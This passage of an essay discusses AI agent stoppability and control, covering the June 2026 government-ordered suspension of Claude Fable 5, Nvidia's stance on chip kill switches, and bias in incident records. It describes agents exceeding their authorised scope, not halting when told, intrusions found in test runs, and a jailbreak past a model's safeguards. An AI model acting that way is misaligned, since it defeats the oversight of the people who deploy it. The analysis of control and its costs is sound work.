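Staying within scope is also different from halting on command. Suppose the retailer authorises its agent to change only the order database. If the agent also opens the payment system, it has exceeded its scope, but it is still stoppable if it halts the instant the engineer revokes its access. An agent that touches only the order database isn't stoppable if it finishes its current batch after she has told it to stop.

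Respecting permissions and being easy to stop support each other. An agent that enters systems it isn't permitted to use might leave a process running where the engineer's stop key can't reach it, and she is less likely to notice a failure in a system she isn't watching. But a customer who wants an agent to respect its permissions mainly wants to need the key less often. OpenAI's decision therefore suggests that control in a broad sense affects whether a product can be sold, but it isn't evidence that a better stop control would have brought in more revenue.

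### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

No customer had asked for the most effective halt in these cases. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. At 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, it received a US government order to suspend access to the model and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* attributes the order to the Department of Commerce.

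The order didn't cover American users, but Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was switching both models off for everybody to make sure it complied. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. Companies that resold access had to cut it off too. One of them, Vercel, told its customers it didn't know if or when the model would return, according to Devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*.

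The government cited national security. Anthropic later said the reason was that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's safeguards that got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. In *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, Fortune's Birchall (2026) raises the possibility that the order had more to do with President Trump's hostility to the company. The security concern was about what people might do with the model, and no Fable agent had run out of control.

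The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and access returned the next day. According to 9to5Mac, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the licence requirement in a letter after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases.

Individual customers wanted their money back, and many had upgraded their subscriptions to try the model, according to the Vietnamese report *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic* by VTC News. Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who had bought or upgraded between 9 and 14 June. Some American users said they had received nothing. Users in the EU had more success because EU law gives them 14 days to cancel a digital service without giving a reason.

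The model that came back was also more restricted. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding. For the first week, subscribers could spend only half their weekly allowance on Fable 5. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* quotes a developer who was "happy, but mostly disappointed" with what he considered a weaker version. BridgeMind, a group that tests models, said the model's debugging score had dropped from 86.2 to 25.9 because the filter kept passing tasks to an older model. Nobody has independently verified that result. These drawbacks came from preventing misuse, so they don't measure the effect of making a model stoppable, but they show how quickly customers notice an alignment tax.

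Businesses worried more about whether a suspension could happen again. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty and is chief technology officer of Accenture, told Birchall that almost nobody had taken seriously the idea that the United States could cut off access. The research firm Gartner advised its clients to list every process the suspension had affected and rank them by importance, autonomy, reversibility and dependence on the model. *Total Recall*, from another research firm, Forrester, advises buyers to ask suppliers which models their products use and how customers will learn of changes. It also expects AI companies to start checking customers' citizenship, which would allow a narrower suspension next time but give buyers another thing to dislike.

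Two companies with alternatives to sell saw an opportunity, so both have an obvious interest in the claims they made. Bull, a computer maker, wrote on its blog that the off switch hadn't needed to be technical, because a letter was enough. Arno Schäfer, chief executive of the Finnish cloud company UpCloud, said that customers now treat dependence on foreign technology as a business continuity issue.

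There is little sign that customers followed through. In research by another cloud company, CUDO Compute, 46 per cent of British organisations said that geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market, but 43 per cent said that cost and performance outweighed such concerns. Warner thinks most executives he speaks to still put cost and performance first. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* also describes businesses as resisting pressure to buy local. Warner sees no ready alternative to the American laboratories. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Washington had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so a customer who switched from Anthropic to OpenAI would still have been exposed to the same government.

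A month after the model's return, Anthropic's annualised revenue reportedly passed $65 billion. Any customers who left were few compared with those who joined, although nobody knows how many more would have joined without the suspension.

### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

A year before the suspension, Nvidia, whose chips run most advanced AI models, had publicly rejected such switches. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* American politicians were considering ways to control chips after export, and Chinese regulators had just asked Nvidia whether its chips contained hidden controls.

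Reber argued that a kill switch built into a chip would give hackers and hostile states a single point to attack, and would damage the world's trust in American technology. He rejected the comparison with remotely wiping a stolen phone, because the phone's owner chooses and controls that feature.

Nvidia wanted to keep selling chips in China, so it had good commercial reasons to say this whether or not the security argument was sound. Those reasons are also evidence about customers, because Nvidia evidently expected foreign buyers to value a chip less if someone in America could turn it off. No sale tested that expectation, since the company said its chips had no such switch.

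### Why it matters who holds the switch

A customer who can stop an agent herself will do so only when she thinks stopping is better for her than letting it continue. Apart from the effort of watching the agent and her occasional mistakes, the control can only help her. Someone else who holds the control will use it for their own reasons, so a job that is going well can also fail because they stopped it.

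In the invented example, an agent with a stop control was worth 51 a night to the retailer, or about 18,600 a year if it ran every night. Suppose the agent depends on one model, and once a year that model is unavailable for 19 nights, as long as Fable 5 was.

| What the retailer does during the suspension | Cost of the suspension | Agent's worth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to another model, worth 40 a night | 209 | about 18,400 |
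| Leaves the work undone, at no further loss | 969 | about 17,600 |
| Has no staff left to do urgent work, and loses 1,000 a night | 19,969 | about −1,400 |

In the first two rows, the suspension costs the retailer 1 and 5 per cent of the agent's yearly value. That would be a nuisance but no reason to give up a good agent, which may be why many European firms haven't changed supplier. In the last row, the retailer would have been better off never adopting the agent. Foreign control of the switch therefore most discourages deep reliance, where the customer gives the agent essential work and keeps no substitute. A developer who wants more deployment trust needs customers who rely on its agent this way.

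So a more reliable off switch isn't always a better product. The retailer wants its own stop orders to work every time, but it would prefer its supplier's to work only under narrow conditions, with notice, and after the agent has left the database in a usable state. For Fable's customers, the halt came on the day of the order, with no warning and no appeal. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair legal process. Such a process would also reduce the discount that customers apply, because they could estimate how likely a suspension was and plan for it.

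A supplier's switch can help the customer when the supplier notices a failure first. If Anthropic's monitoring caught a fault at 3 a.m. while the retailer's engineer slept, she would be glad that Anthropic stopped the agent without waiting for her. The supplier would in effect raise her detection rate.

The switch can also be worth having even if customers dislike it. Hugging Face wasn't OpenAI's customer in the test that harmed it, and it couldn't stop the agents itself. Like the shoppers in the earlier example, it needed someone who could stop an agent when the owner wouldn't or couldn't. The kill-switch bill in Congress is meant to meet the same need. Buyers have little reason to pay extra for such a switch, but they have good reason to ask who can stop an agent that is advertised as reliably stoppable.

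### Failures get reported and successful stops don't

All of these cases reached the public because something went wrong, so the databases can show how stop controls fail but are nearly useless for estimating how often. People who successfully interrupt a coding agent don't usually report it. Suppose that users give 10,000 stop orders and 9,900 work at once. If newspapers report ten of the 100 failures and one of the successes, ten of the eleven reported stops will be failures, although the true failure rate is 1 per cent.

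Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their sources probably contain too many severe outcomes, consumer products and cases from the English-language press, and too few failures that firms caught internally. When they checked 280 of the database entries they had passed over, they found that 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that their search missed roughly 230 of about 920 cases. None of the 23 needed a new category, so their list of failure types is probably more complete than their list of incidents.

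The record is also missing failures that nobody has noticed. Anthropic found its three intrusions only by going back through old test runs, and few firms keep records good enough to do the same. These omissions have the opposite effect, making agents look safer than they are, so one can't assume that agents are safer than the headlines imply.

Customers' later decisions are even harder to observe, because it doesn't make the news when a firm quietly widens its agent's permissions after a year of successful stops or lets a contract lapse after an incident.
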